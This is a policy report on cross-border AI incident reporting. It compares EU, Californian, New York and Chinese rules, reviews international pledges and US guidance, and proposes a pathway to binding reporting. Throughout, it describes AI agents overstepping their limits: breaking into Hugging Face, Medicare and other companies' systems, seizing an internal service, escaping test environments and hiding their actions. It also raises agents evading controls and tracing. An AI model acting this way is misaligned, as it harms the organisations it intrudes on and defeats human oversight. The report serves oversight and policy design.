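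American officials instead asked for information after the incident. Fifteen states told OpenAI to preserve its documents, and weeks later Alabama's attorney general sent the company a subpoena, according to The Next Web. A subpoena can produce more detail than an incident report, but officials can issue one only after they have heard of the incident. In this case, that depended on Hugging Face and OpenAI disclosing it publicly.

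### What China's rules cover

China has much shorter deadlines, but its main reporting rules cover cybersecurity incidents rather than AI failures as such. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued its National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures in September 2025, and they took effect that November. They define an incident as an event that harms a network, an information system, or the data or applications on it, with negative effects on the state, society or the economy. Possible causes include attacks, human actions and faults in software or hardware. An AI failure can qualify if it damages a network, but a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice would not.

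A company or agency that operates a network must first grade an incident on a four-level scale, and must report it if it falls in the top three levels. A leak of more than a million people's personal information would qualify. Operators of critical infrastructure must report within one hour of learning of an incident, central government bodies within two hours, and other operators within four.

These duties fall on the operator of the affected network. If a Chinese developer's agent broke into a Chinese version of Hugging Face, the victim would have to report the breach within hours if it was serious enough. The developer would have to report damage to its own network, but the measures do not clearly require it to report what its agent did to someone else's. NIS2 does not clearly require this either.

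China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI deal mainly with illegal content. A company that finds its service producing such content must stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities. The measures exclude AI that a company develops or uses without offering it to the public in China, so they would not cover an internal test like OpenAI's. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 call for better monitoring of AI risks but do not require developers to report AI incidents.

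### How the laws compare

| Law | Who reports | Threshold | Clock | Recipient | Internal testing | Near misses | Duty to warn another country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incident | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Disputed | No | No |
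| EU AI Act, Article 73 (in practice from December 2027) | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incident | 2 to 15 days | Authorities where the incident happened | Generally no | No | Only in effect, and only within the EU |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services, or an appropriate authority for imminent danger | Yes | Only some cases of deception | No |
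| New York, RAISE Act, and Illinois, SB 315 (from 2027) | Large frontier developers | Essentially California's definition | 72 hours | State authorities | Broadly as in California | Broadly as in California | No |
| China, cybersecurity measures | Network operators | One of the top three grades of cybersecurity incident | 1 to 4 hours | Sector regulators, police or cyberspace authorities | Only if it harms a network | No | No |

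The EU and California would each have missed the breach for a different reason. Under EU law, the main doubt is whether the Act applies to internal tests. California's law does apply to them, but its threshold for harm is far above what the agents caused. The breach would have been clearly reportable if EU law had California's scope, or if Californian law had the Code's category for cybersecurity breaches.

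The omission of near misses is more serious, because reporting them could have given regulators a chance to act before the breach. On 5 July OpenAI knew that its agents had taken control of an internal service. If near misses had been reportable within 72 hours, OpenAI would have had to tell a regulator by 8 July, three days before the agents entered Hugging Face. The regulator might then have asked why OpenAI had restarted its tests. Or it might have done nothing with the report, since three days is not long to understand a problem that OpenAI's own staff had misjudged.

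Such events are fairly common. In May 2026 METR published a study of 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, including escapes from test environments and attempts to hide what they had done. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied information for it voluntarily, The Decoder reports. If companies had to report near misses, as GovAI recommends, governments would get this kind of information without waiting for companies to agree to a study.

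### The missing duty to warn other countries

Article 73 comes closest to requiring an international warning. If recruitment software from a German company seriously harmed applicants in Spain, the company would have to report to the Spanish authorities, so the affected country would hear about it directly. National authorities must also immediately tell the Commission about any serious incident. But nobody has to warn a country outside the EU, even if the same software is used there.

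Article 55 requires a developer to report to the AI Office, wherever the victim is. The Act allows the Commission to share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have a confidentiality agreement. The Commission could use this power to warn an affected government, but it is not required to. A country without such an agreement might have to wait while officials decided what they could safely disclose.

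The AI Office may not know which countries to warn. Three months after the Hugging Face breach, it was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic where the EU had been affected. OpenAI's timeline records that the agents took credentials from Hugging Face machines in four cloud regions, but doesn't name the regions. A first report needs to list the countries where affected systems or users are known to be, even if the list is incomplete.

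SB 53 lets California pass reports to its legislature and governor, other state agencies and the federal government, but does not mention foreign governments. The federal government could forward a warning, but a state law cannot make it do so. The 24-hour rule might allow a report to go directly to a foreign government, because the "appropriate" authority for an incident that endangers people abroad could arguably be a foreign one. That interpretation is untested, and it would help only if lives were at risk.

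China's measures require fast reporting, but only to higher authorities. For the most serious incidents at critical infrastructure, the sector regulator must alert the national cyberspace and police authorities within half an hour of receiving a report. The measures do not require any of these bodies to contact another country.

None of these laws clearly requires a developer to tell the victim, either. OpenAI informed Hugging Face voluntarily. If it had instead discovered on 20 July that its agents had copied files from a hospital in Peru without hurting anyone, it could have decided that no report was due in California and that EU law did not apply. Even if it had reported the incident to the AI Office, nobody would have had to tell Peru.

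Virkkunen has warned that incidents like the Hugging Face breach are often international and likely to happen again. According to Uuk, she said the EU was raising the issue in the G7, the G20 and the United Nations.

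## International pledges and pilots for sharing AI incident reports

National laws do not clearly require anyone to warn a foreign government about an AI incident, so governments have turned to voluntary agreements. In the autumn of 2026, they issued two declarations and proposed a pilot, while the United States began building its own reporting process. Neither declaration sets a deadline for warning another country or a penalty for failing to do so.

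### The OECD's common form

The OECD's 2025 policy paper *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* had already set out a common form that governments could have used, with 29 criteria for describing an incident. The criteria are meant to help policymakers identify high-risk systems, assess current and emerging risks, and judge how AI affects people and the planet. Countries can adapt the framework to their own policies and laws.

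The form is most useful for studying incidents after they happen, because an analyst can compare matching fields to see whether incidents reported by different countries share a cause. But the form alone doesn't ensure that anyone is warned, because a country can fill it in and never send it.

Letting countries adapt the framework also makes their records less comparable. Two countries that each used 15 of the 29 criteria could have as few as one in common, unless both required the same core fields. The OECD's policy paper is not binding, so companies must report those fields only if their government writes them into a rule.

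Few governments appear to have adopted the framework by late 2026. In October, Singapore's prime minister proposed that countries begin by agreeing on incident categories. In November, nine governments, seven of them OECD members, still treated aligning their classifications as future work. Some agencies may have been using the form by then, but it had not become the shared language that the OECD intended.

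### The Call for Control

On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Norway and Finland published a one-page statement with a group of other leaders. They cited recent cases of AI systems getting around test safeguards and gaining access to real-world systems without permission, and made requests of companies, governments and UN members (President of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

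Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries signed the statement at launch, according to the President of Finland's announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). They included the leaders of Germany, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. The statement stayed open for endorsement. A day later, Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) reported 21 countries plus the Commission. AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026) reported 22 countries by late October.

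The original signatories did not include the United States, China, Britain, France or Japan, so none of them was home to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Few would be in a position to warn other countries about an AI incident, and most would need warnings from abroad.

The leaders mentioned incidents in only part of one sentence, which called on governments and regional organisations to strengthen transparency, "including shared reporting of serious safety incidents". They did not define a serious safety incident, mention near misses, say who should receive the reports or set a date. A signatory that did not share an incident would risk only some embarrassment.

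Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese was among the original signatories of the Call. He signed it two days after his office learned of the Medicare breach and three days before he told the public. He broke no commitment by waiting, because the Call sets no deadline for reporting.

The leaders also asked UN members to explore creating an international institution that would set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI models cross certain capability thresholds. But an incident may occur without a model crossing a threshold. If an older, weaker model broke into the computers of a hospital abroad, for example, the institution might have no reason to call a meeting.

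### Singapore's proposal for a pilot

Singapore took up the reporting idea soon afterwards. On 24 September, Tan Kiat How, a minister of state for digital development, argued that countries with different approaches to regulation could still find common ground on incident reporting (Lee, 2026, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*). Prime Minister Lawrence Wong went further on 12 October, when he called for an independent global watchdog that could audit AI systems and gradually tighten its requirements (Zaidi, 2026, *PM Wong calls for an independent global body to oversee AI policies*).

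On 28 October, Wong proposed a much smaller plan to other leaders, a voluntary pilot for those interested, at an online meeting that Norway and Finland hosted with the European Commission and 22 countries. EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026) explains that the pilot would cover serious failures and near misses that governments, businesses and other users of AI encounter. Participants would agree on incident categories and the details to record, then look for a secure way to collect and exchange the reports. Wong wanted them to find out what works before considering "a wider framework".

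Suppose a tax office in Nairobi finds that its AI assistant has repeatedly tried to send taxpayers' files to an outside address, and that a filter has blocked every attempt. No one was harmed, so the office probably has no legal duty to report the attempts. A ministry in Estonia that uses the same model would still want to know about them, if only to check that its own filter works. Under Wong's pilot, Kenya could tell Estonia without first proving that the model was at fault.

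Wong started with users because most of what governments know about the safety of frontier models comes from the companies that make them. The 2026 breaches give this argument mixed support. Hugging Face noticed the July intrusion before OpenAI did, but Services Australia learned of the Medicare breach only from OpenAI's email. Both cases involved agents OpenAI was running internally, where no customer could see them. A pilot limited to users would miss the early signs of such incidents, though Wong presented user reports as a supplement to information from developers.

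Wong compared the idea to aviation, where investigators study near misses as well as accidents. He said that exchanges should respect legitimate security and commercial sensitivities, but this mostly protects secrets and would not necessarily stop someone from using a hospital's report against the hospital. Aviation's reporting system has a safe harbour for those who report, and a pilot scheme for sharing AI incident reports would probably need one too.

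Wong also suggested dividing the work among small groups of countries from different regions and building on existing efforts. Small groups could help the pilot start quickly, since five willing governments can agree on a form sooner than 22 can, but they could also leave out the countries with the most relevant information.

After the meeting, Finland and Norway announced that experts from interested countries would discuss how to improve AI safety and security. According to EconoTimes, they gave no timetable and did not say in their statement that the pilot had been accepted or would launch. Wong's proposal does not specify who would hold the reports. Because participation would be voluntary, a country that joined and then reported nothing would face no penalty.

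### The Paris Call

Companies joined governments in the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Emmanuel Macron launched on 9 November. About 50 people took part in the talks, including the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic and the president of Microsoft.

The list of signatories changed within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil society groups. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published on 10 November, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and drops the Japanese developer Sakana AI without explanation, leaving nine companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Hugging Face are on both lists.

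Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussions. Google's absence matters because its Gemini agents entered three companies' systems in 2026. Singapore and Australia had both endorsed the Call for Control, but neither is on the Dutch list, so both were outside the Paris group. One of them had proposed the pilot, and the other had waited longest for a warning.

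On incidents, the signatories say they "are committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems". They call rapid alert systems essential and want them to build on existing arrangements, including those for cybersecurity. In the next paragraph, they only "recognize the value of" improving existing reporting arrangements and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and none of them promises to create one.

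Under the pledge, signatories would share timely information on serious cyber incidents, "AI control incidents" and other signs that serious harm may be coming. The information could pass between companies, between governments, or from one to the other. If the signatories understand a control incident as American agencies do, the pledge includes events that never leave a developer's own network, such as the takeover of an internal service by OpenAI's agents, which the company discovered on 5 July.

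The Paris Call does not specify how soon "timely" is, which office should receive a report or what happens if nobody sends one. OpenAI had already promised after the Medicare breach to notify affected parties immediately. That promise is more precise than anything about incidents in the Paris Call, so signing probably added little to OpenAI's commitments. It may have meant more for signatories that had made no such promise.

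Other parts of the declaration are worded more firmly. Developers commit to building ways to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. Governments commit to offering whistleblowers secure channels to raise concerns about systemic risks without fear of retaliation. These channels could be the most useful part of the declaration for incident reporting, because an employee could tell an official about a breach the company had kept quiet.

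Harm across borders comes up only in a passage about accountability, where governments recognise that the law needs to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage in other countries. Clearer law could eventually help foreign victims win compensation, but they would first have to find out what had happened.

Macron wrote that day that the meeting had secured commitments from everyone, including on better sharing of alerts after serious incidents. That is a generous reading of the text. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration was weak, which is true of its language on incidents. Stanciuc noted that it contained no shared limits on risk. Supporters could argue that undemanding language attracts more signatories and lets governments begin with the cybersecurity channels they already have, but even this language did not persuade the United States or Google.

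The wording on verification also changed late. The version France published, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), includes verification among the areas needing immediate results, while the text on the Canadian prime minister's site does not. The declaration still provides no way to check whether a signatory has reported its incidents.

### The American reporting process

The United States has focused on getting reports to its own officials. In October the White House's new task force on advanced AI, the Super Intelligence Force, told AI companies that they must immediately report any incident involving their models and quickly repair the damage, according to Hoefer. A task force cannot make this a legal duty just by announcing it.

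The task force held its first formal meeting a few days later and assigned Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, to design a process for AI companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. Having a defence official design the process may make companies feel safer handing over details that attackers could exploit, but it could also make the information harder to share abroad if officials decide to classify it.

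The next day, three federal agencies issued more detailed guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (October 2026), which introduced the term "control incident". The agencies were NIST, the government's standards institute; NSA, which handles signals intelligence; and CISA, which handles cybersecurity. The ten practices in the guidance are voluntary and mainly intended for organisations that train or test highly capable agents with little human supervision. Three concern reporting: coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly.

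The guidance also covers near misses, which it defines as events that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. Hoefer reports that it sets up channels for companies to tell the three agencies about both kinds of event. An agent following a criminal's instructions does not count as a control incident, because somebody directed the attack. The task force's planned process is broader and would cover hacks and jailbreaks, in which people get a model to ignore its safeguards.

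A foreign government could benefit from the practice of notifying affected parties. If a developer followed it after its agent entered a Kenyan ministry's systems, the developer would contact the ministry. Other countries using the same model would not be affected parties, at least not yet, so they would depend on a public statement or on the US government passing the warning along. The channels Hoefer describes lead to American agencies, and the task force asked Michael for a way to inform federal officials. Neither gives other governments a right to be told about an incident.

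Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The agencies did include victims in their list of practices, but the practices are voluntary, so a victim cannot insist that a developer follow them. A victim also may not know that there is anything to ask about.

American officials are still working out how to divide responsibility for AI incidents among developers, deployers and users. In May, NIST held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants, and published the findings in November. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists this division of responsibilities and incident information sharing as areas for future work. Without a settled division, each party could assume that another is reporting the incident.

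Companies can also publish reports without waiting for officials. On 16 September OpenAI introduced a framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing cases of unintended model behaviour, and it released six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour, according to AsiaOne. Publication reaches every government at the same time, but the company still decides what to include and when, and it cannot safely publish a weakness that the victim has not yet fixed.

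### What is operating and what has followed

The table shows how far each arrangement had got by early December 2026.

| Arrangement | Stage | Who would receive reports |
|---|---|---|
| OECD framework | Published for voluntary use | Each country decides |
| Call for Control | Agreed by its signatories | Not specified |
| Singapore's pilot | Proposed | Participating countries |
| Expert talks led by Finland and Norway | Announced without a timetable | Not specified |
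| Paris Call | Agreed by its signatories | Governments and AI companies |
| US task force's process | Announced, with an official assigned to design it | Federal officials |
| US agencies' practices | Published, with voluntary reporting channels | NIST, NSA and CISA, as well as affected parties and the public |

The American agencies' channels come closest to a working arrangement, but they are national. The international texts would have to name at least a recipient before anyone could use them to send a warning.

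Norway will also make frontier AI safety its main priority when it chairs Nordic-Baltic cooperation on digital policy in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). This priority does not deal directly with incidents, but the Nordic and Baltic countries already work together closely, so they would be well placed to try a pilot like Wong's.

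On 12 November, three days after the Paris meeting, Norway also signed the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (Cabinet Office, 2026) with Britain. The two countries' AI institutes plan to share good practice on security and testing and exchange knowledge about the risks of advanced systems. The statement creates no legal obligations and does not mention incident reports, but officials who regularly discuss tests will know whom to call after a breach, and such familiarity has mattered in cybersecurity.

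A wider network of national AI institutes, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, already exists. Its founding members in 2024 included the United States, where the largest developers are based, along with Australia, Kenya and Singapore, so it could connect the United States with countries that need warnings. The Paris signatories want the network to help make test methods and results easier to compare across regions. Passing on urgent reports would be a new role for it, and the Paris Call does not include that role.

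The UN Security Council met on 23 September to discuss AI. The Paris signatories cited the meeting as part of the groundwork for cooperation but did not describe any reporting channel that came out of it.

Warnings between the United States and China would matter a great deal because either country could mistake an AI agent's break-in for espionage. The two countries held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither the talks nor the agreement set up a way to report AI incidents. The Paris Call cannot provide one while both countries remain outside it.

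## A pathway from voluntary to binding AI incident reporting

Under the pledges of autumn 2026, each signatory decides whether and when to share an incident report. An escalation pathway would gradually remove that choice through agreed steps and triggers that make voluntary reporting binding. Nobody appears to have published a complete pathway for AI incidents, but published proposals cover parts of one, including a common form, a pilot, reforms to national laws and criteria for an international response. The order of the stages below, the numerical targets and most of the triggers are inferences from how telecoms and cyber reporting developed.

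| Stage | Entry condition | Measure of success | Trigger for the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contacts and a common form | Several governments each name an office | 90% of contacts answer an unannounced test within 24 hours | Two successful tests in a row |
| Voluntary pilot | Working contacts and a short list of compulsory fields | Participants report most of the incidents they know about | A review, on a date fixed in advance, finds that too many went unreported |
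| National duties on companies | The pilot has shown which definitions work | Regulators in different countries classify the same test cases alike | The main developers' home countries have matching duties, or a regulator gets a report that never reaches the affected country |
| Duty on states to warn affected states | Governments may legally share company reports abroad | Warnings arrive within 24 hours of the sending government learning of the incident | A serious incident leaves evidence in more than one country |
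| Joint investigation | Rules on preserving evidence and on who leads | Investigators publish a cause, and other developers check for it | None, but the findings feed into revised thresholds |

A reluctant government could use each trigger to stall by arguing that the time isn't right. Fixed review dates and published test results would make this harder. A bad enough incident could push governments through several stages at once, as Chernobyl did for nuclear accident reporting.

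### Starting with contacts and a pilot

The first stage needs no treaty and little money, because most governments already have cyber contacts who could receive AI warnings. The 90% target for replies is higher than the response rate in the UN directory's tests, because a government with an urgent warning can't rely on a list if a third of the contacts don't reply.

The OECD's published form could serve as the common form if governments made a few fields compulsory. The Medicare case suggests five: the affected system, the time of the incident, the countries known to be affected, what the recipient should check or block, and a person to call. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, an August 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests using a prearranged technical channel before anyone publicly assigns blame. Through it, governments could exchange limited evidence and clarify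 their intentions privately.

Better channels for sharing information about AI incidents have some expert support. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society, ranked information and incident sharing second in importance, behind a national deterrence strategy, but only sixth for cost-effectiveness.

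The pilot is based on Singapore's proposal, and industry has apparently proposed something similar. According to thenote.app, a site that publishes summaries, a scheme called SAFE would have developers, cloud providers and infrastructure operators report unauthorised access, data breaches and near misses. They would also preserve their agents' prompts and activity records, and promptly notify anyone affected. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI already have an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, but the Future of Life Institute (2025) found details of its implementation and use unclear.

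A pilot also needs a way to measure how many incidents go unreported. The FCC could measure participation in its voluntary trial because companies had to state when they had no outage to report. AI companies could likewise state each month when they had no incidents, but some might do so falsely. A better check would be to compare the reports with incidents that later came to light through victims, journalists or courts. If participants had known about ten such incidents and reported four, the reporting rate would be 40%. The rate for all incidents could be lower, since some never come to light.

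Participants would also need a reason to stay active. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests that developers pay a deposit before joining and get it back in instalments as long as they take part in good faith. Deposits might deter small companies, but the largest developers could easily afford them.

The review should happen after about a year. If the pilot had captured nearly all incidents, compulsory reporting would add little and governments could extend the pilot. Otherwise, they would have evidence that voluntary reporting misses incidents, the kind of evidence that persuaded the FCC to make reporting compulsory in 2004.

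### GovAI's reforms to national laws

GovAI published seven recommendations on 18 September 2026 to address the gaps that the Hugging Face breach exposed in American state laws and EU rules. Two would extend reporting to near misses and to incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.

The wider scope might still miss incidents at outside testing firms. Google's Gemini broke into three companies during an outside lab's test run, and Fischer and Presta write that Google told the public nearly two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes how, in October, agents that the evaluation firm Trajectory Labs was testing repeatedly tried to get into the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation. A law that covers only frontier developers might not require the testing firm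 to report, and the developer might not know what had happened. The duty to report should therefore also fall on whoever is running the agent.

To help establish what happened, GovAI recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever is responsible for it, and rules on what data developers must preserve. Better tracing could have helped Services Australia realise that it was dealing with an AI agent and know whom to call. One method would be for agents to identify themselves to the systems they contact, but an agent trying to evade controls might not.

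*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* gives more detail on what to preserve: activity logs, system documentation, and information about the tools the agent used. Investigators need all of these because different causes can look alike from outside. The victim's server log would probably look much the same whether an agent entered a forbidden server because of something in its training, because a web page contained malicious instructions, or because it misunderstood the request.

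The last two recommendations are to test safe harbours that encourage early, candid reports and to require developers to plan repairs. The second includes follow-up to check that developers make the repairs and that the whole industry learns the lessons. Such follow-up might have mattered in July, before OpenAI restarted its cyber tests.

These reforms would produce comparable reports only if countries also used similar thresholds. In *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) note that the EU's and California's thresholds are far apart. They suggest a five-level severity scale that can capture incidents falling between the two, and measurable criteria to replace legal phrases that are hard to apply quickly.

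China would also need to be part of this work. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) describes a Chinese technical committee's September 2025 guide to security emergencies in generative AI services. Regulators from several countries could separately classify the same ten cases and compare their answers. Any disagreements would show them which definitions to fix before a real incident.

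### A 72-hour clock applied to the Medicare breach

Suppose a law had required OpenAI to notify the Australian government within 72 hours, OpenAI had used all of that time, and the government had still taken 14 days to tell the public. The date the public found out would depend heavily on when the 72 hours began.

| Delay | What happened | Clock starts at the break-in | Clock starts at discovery |
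|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in to OpenAI's discovery | up to 54 days | within the 3 days allowed | up to 54 days |
| Discovery to notice | at least 29 days | within the same 3 days | 3 days |
| Notice to public announcement | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days |
| Total | 97 days | 17 days | 71 days |

If the clock had started at the break-in, OpenAI would have had until about 5am on Monday 22 June. But there is no sign that its security team knew of the breach until August, so the company would probably have broken the law for weeks without realising. The 17-day total is realistic only if OpenAI had monitored its agents well enough to notice the break-in within three days. A penalty for late reporting would have given it a strong reason to do so, but could also punish a careful company for missing something subtle. If the law excused companies that didn't know about a breach, the clock would in effect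 start at discovery.

A deadline counted from discovery on 12 August would have required a notice by 15 August, 26 days before OpenAI's email. This would have removed almost all of the avoidable wait between discovery and notice, but it would not have shortened the long period before discovery or the Australian government's delays. The deadline would have fallen on a Saturday. In September, Services Australia waited until after the weekend to start its checks, so a prompt notice would have helped less if nobody was on duty.

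Companies could also argue about what counts as discovery. OpenAI might have argued that it discovered the breach only after it understood the facts. American health privacy rules deal with this by treating a breach as discovered once an organisation would have known of it through reasonable diligence. An AI law could use similar wording and require companies to review their agents' records within, say, 14 days of each run. Under that rule and a 72-hour deadline starting at discovery, OpenAI would have had to notify Australia by 6 July, and the public would have heard by 20 July, 31 days after the break-in.

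### Objections to near-miss reports and safe harbours

Wei and Heim cite an estimate that near misses may be up to 300 times as common as harmful events. At that rate, a developer with ten harmful incidents a year would have 3,000 near misses, or about eight a day, and officials could easily overlook the important ones. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's main safety body, makes a related point when it calls for timely notification of "actionable information to the right sets of actors". Requiring companies to report every near miss they find to a regulator could also discourage monitoring, because a company that watches its agents closely would face more paperwork and embarrassment than one that barely looks.

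Narrower definitions would solve much of the problem of too many reports. Gomez and colleagues propose sending an international alert about a near miss only if the harm would have been severe and the same failure could affect other developers or countries. A national law could require prompt reports of such events and a quarterly summary of the rest, much as EU governments send ENISA summaries that include near misses.

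The effect on monitoring is harder to fix. Regulators would have to require a minimum level of monitoring, and penalise companies for failing to monitor or report rather than for the incidents they find. Companies would still have to judge how bad an averted incident could have been, which OpenAI's staff arguably got wrong in July.

Critics could also cite the Trajectory case to argue that voluntary reports are better. Trajectory and Epoch both published accounts of the incident without being required to, and Trajectory described its own oversight failures in detail. Neely thinks each was under pressure to be open because it knew the other would publish, though he acknowledges that both also had reputational reasons. A hospital that never noticed an intruder could not put that kind of pressure on a developer, so voluntary reporting is weakest when victims know little about the incident.

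The strongest argument against a safe harbour is that it could shift the cost of an incident onto the victim. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Peruvian hospital's network and the company promptly reported it, the safe harbour could prevent the hospital from using that report as evidence in court, even if it had no other account of what happened.

Like CIRCIA, a well-designed safe harbour would protect the report but not the underlying facts, so the hospital could still seek the company's logs by other means. This would be slow and expensive for a foreign hospital, so the company should lose its protection unless it promptly tells the victim about the incident and hands over the relevant records. Lawmakers could also deny protection to companies that hide an incident or act with gross negligence.

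A safe harbour in one country also does not bind prosecutors in another. A promise from Washington would not have protected OpenAI when the Australian government was considering whether to refer the Medicare breach to the police. Governments would need to agree that the limits on a report's use still apply when they pass it abroad. For now, discussion in the United States seems to concern domestic regulators. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item on a software company's site, reports that the White House task force has urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents. GovAI's suggestion to test safe harbours first is sensible, given how few American railway companies joined a reporting system that offered one.

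### When an AI incident needs an international response

Even with good national laws, governments need a way to decide which incidents require other countries to act. Gomez and colleagues propose a series of questions with three possible outcomes. Escalation triggers an international response, an alert provides information or support, and all other incidents need no international action.

| Question | What a yes leads to |
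|---|---|
| Was an AI system a cause? | Continue, noting how confident the assessor is |
| Is the system in scope? | Continue |
| Has an AI system given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, has someone stolen a dangerous model's weights without confirmed containment, or is the developer unable to confirm that it can stop its system? | Escalate immediately |
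| Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? | Assess them together |
| Has the harm reached the top two levels of the severity scale? | Escalate |
| Has harm occurred in at least two countries, or is it spreading across borders? | Escalate, or in milder cases send an alert |
| Does irreversible harm have consequences for other countries? | Escalate |
| Did a near miss reveal a severe weakness that others may share? | Send an alert |

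The time limit for grouping incidents depends on what they have in common. It is about 30 days for a shared technical cause, such as the same model, 60 days for similar uses of different systems, and 90 days for the same behaviour in different models. The longer periods allow time to spot a pattern across several companies.

The paper treats military AI inconsistently. It says the framework excludes no domain, but its tests apply a military exclusion to rule out a military targeting case that would have been the most severe of the ten. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, a May 2026 forum post by Gomez and Machado, presents the same criteria, but it comes from the same project and so is not independent support for them.

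OpenAI's discovery on 5 July that its agents controlled an internal service is a good test of how the criteria apply to a contained near miss. No immediate trigger applies, because OpenAI could still stop the agents. An assessor would probably group the event with the agents' probing of the internal network on 27 June, but together the two had caused little harm. The result therefore depends on the near-miss question. The weakness was relevant to other developers because they run similar tests, but whether the averted harm would have been severe is debatable. Six days later the agents broke into Hugging Face. If that breach counts as severe, other countries should have received an alert on 5 July; otherwise, the criteria required no action. An assessor on 5 July would have had to guess how severe the averted harm would have been.

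The Medicare breach is a harder test. By the time OpenAI discovered it, the agent had presumably finished its task, so the company did not have a running system it could not stop. No personal information is known to have leaked, so the harm was probably below the top two levels. The breach occurred in only one country and was no longer spreading. Assessed alone, it would trigger at most an alert, and only if it counted as a severe near miss.

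Grouping the two incidents could change the result. The Hugging Face intrusion began 22 days after the Medicare breach, within the 30-day period, so an assessor could combine them if they shared a technical cause. Together they harmed organisations in the United States and Australia, which would justify escalation. But in August only OpenAI could have connected them.

This result is odd, because this break-in did more than any other to put cross-border reporting on the agenda. The criteria were designed for deciding when countries need to act together, which calls for a much higher threshold than deciding whether to tell one victim. A duty to warn should therefore have its own lower threshold. Governments could require a warning whenever an AI system enters or disrupts a computer system in another country without authorisation, and use the framework to decide whether to involve anyone else.

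### How states came to accept a duty to warn

The nuclear industry started with voluntary reporting rules. In January 1985 the IAEA published guidelines on which accidents countries should report to their neighbours and what information to include. When a reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union did not warn the countries downwind. Workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout on 28 April, and the Soviet government made a short public announcement that evening.

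Five months later, states adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It requires a country to notify others "forthwith" if an accident may spread radioactive material across borders in amounts that matter for their safety. The disaster made such a duty hard to oppose, and the earlier guidelines gave negotiators a text to work from. States also made the convention easier to accept by leaving reports of nuclear weapons accidents voluntary. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) recommends preparing for an AI crisis in a similar way, with ready-made treaty texts, agreed red lines, and formal crisis-response powers for national AI institutes.

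The convention relies on the country responsible for an accident to admit it. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia denied that its nuclear plant there was the source, and no country has accepted responsibility. An AI treaty would have the same weakness if only the developer's government could decide whether an incident had occurred.

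Public health has a better procedure for this. The 2003 outbreak of SARS, a deadly respiratory disease that China had been slow to report, helped persuade governments to adopt the current International Health Regulations in 2005. A few diseases, including smallpox and SARS, always require notification. For other events, officials ask four questions:

- Is the public health impact serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
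- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

A government must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) of an event if it answers yes to at least two of the questions. It has 48 hours to assess an urgent event and another 24 to notify the WHO. If the WHO hears of an outbreak from someone else, it can ask the government about it and expect a first reply within 24 hours.

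An AI version of this test would probably have covered the Medicare breach. Although the harm was limited, two of the answers would have been yes, because the incident was unusual and similar agents could have broken into systems in other countries. A right to ask questions, like the WHO's, would also be useful for AI, because an affected country could start an inquiry from a strange entry in a server log.

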